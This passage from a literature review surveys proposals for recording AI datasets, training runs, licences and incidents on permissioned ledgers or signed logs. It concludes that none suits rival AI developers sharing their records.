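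*Is Your AI Truly Yours?* (Sai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents IBIS, a system built on Canton to record datasets, the models trained on them and copyright licences. Several rival developers could use the same network. In tests, a model's owner could find its datasets in about 1.5 seconds and its licences in about 3. IBIS does not record how much computation the training took or what went wrong afterwards.

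Other designs serve a single industry. *A Blockchain-based Traceability System for AI-Driven Engine Blade Inspection* (2026) uses Fabric to record the results of an AI model's engine blade inspections, with the model's name and version. At least three organisations must endorse each entry, and a regulator is a member of the channel. The images stay outside the ledger, as the text of B's report does. *Compliant AI Infrastructure for Regulated Finance* (2026) would record the actions of AI agents on a permissioned ledger for a financial firm's own auditors and its supervisors.

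Proposals for recording training itself are usually meant to check whether someone did the work correctly. *Blockchains for Internet of Things* (2024) suggests documenting each pass through the training data on a permissioned ledger, for example when hospitals share models. In *OVIG* (2026), a company that trains a model for a client posts commitments to a blockchain, and a committee then checks randomly chosen parts of the run, so the company cannot prepare only those parts. A, B and C could have their auditor choose what to check in the same way. However, OVIG assumes that most of the committee is honest, and it does not keep the data private during a dispute, which rival developers would find hard to accept.

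Some designs don't use a shared ledger. *AIBoMGen* (2026) produces signed records of training runs that outsiders can verify by comparing hashes, though its prototype handles only fairly simple models. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) specifies an append-only log, based partly on transparency logs, to record how members of the public took part in decisions about AI.

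Shared incident records have received less attention. *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (2022) suggests that blockchains could hold permanent public records of AI accidents and mistakes, but it is about open blockchains. *Setting Up a Blockchain-Based AI Incident Reporting System*, a guide from the vendor Chainscore Labs, covers reporting and investigating model failures on a ledger.

The closest match for rivals' training runs comes from work on treaties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a registry for data centres. It also discusses a data centre, trusted by both sides, that would repeat parts of a training run to check the operator's account of it. The rivals are countries, and the method relies on trusted hardware and access to the full training record rather than on a permissioned ledger.

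None of these proposals describes a permissioned ledger on which competing AI developers would record their own training runs or incidents for each other. In the designs for business partners, each party needs the others' entries to get paid, prove a licence or pass an inspection, an advantage that a ledger for rival developers would lack.
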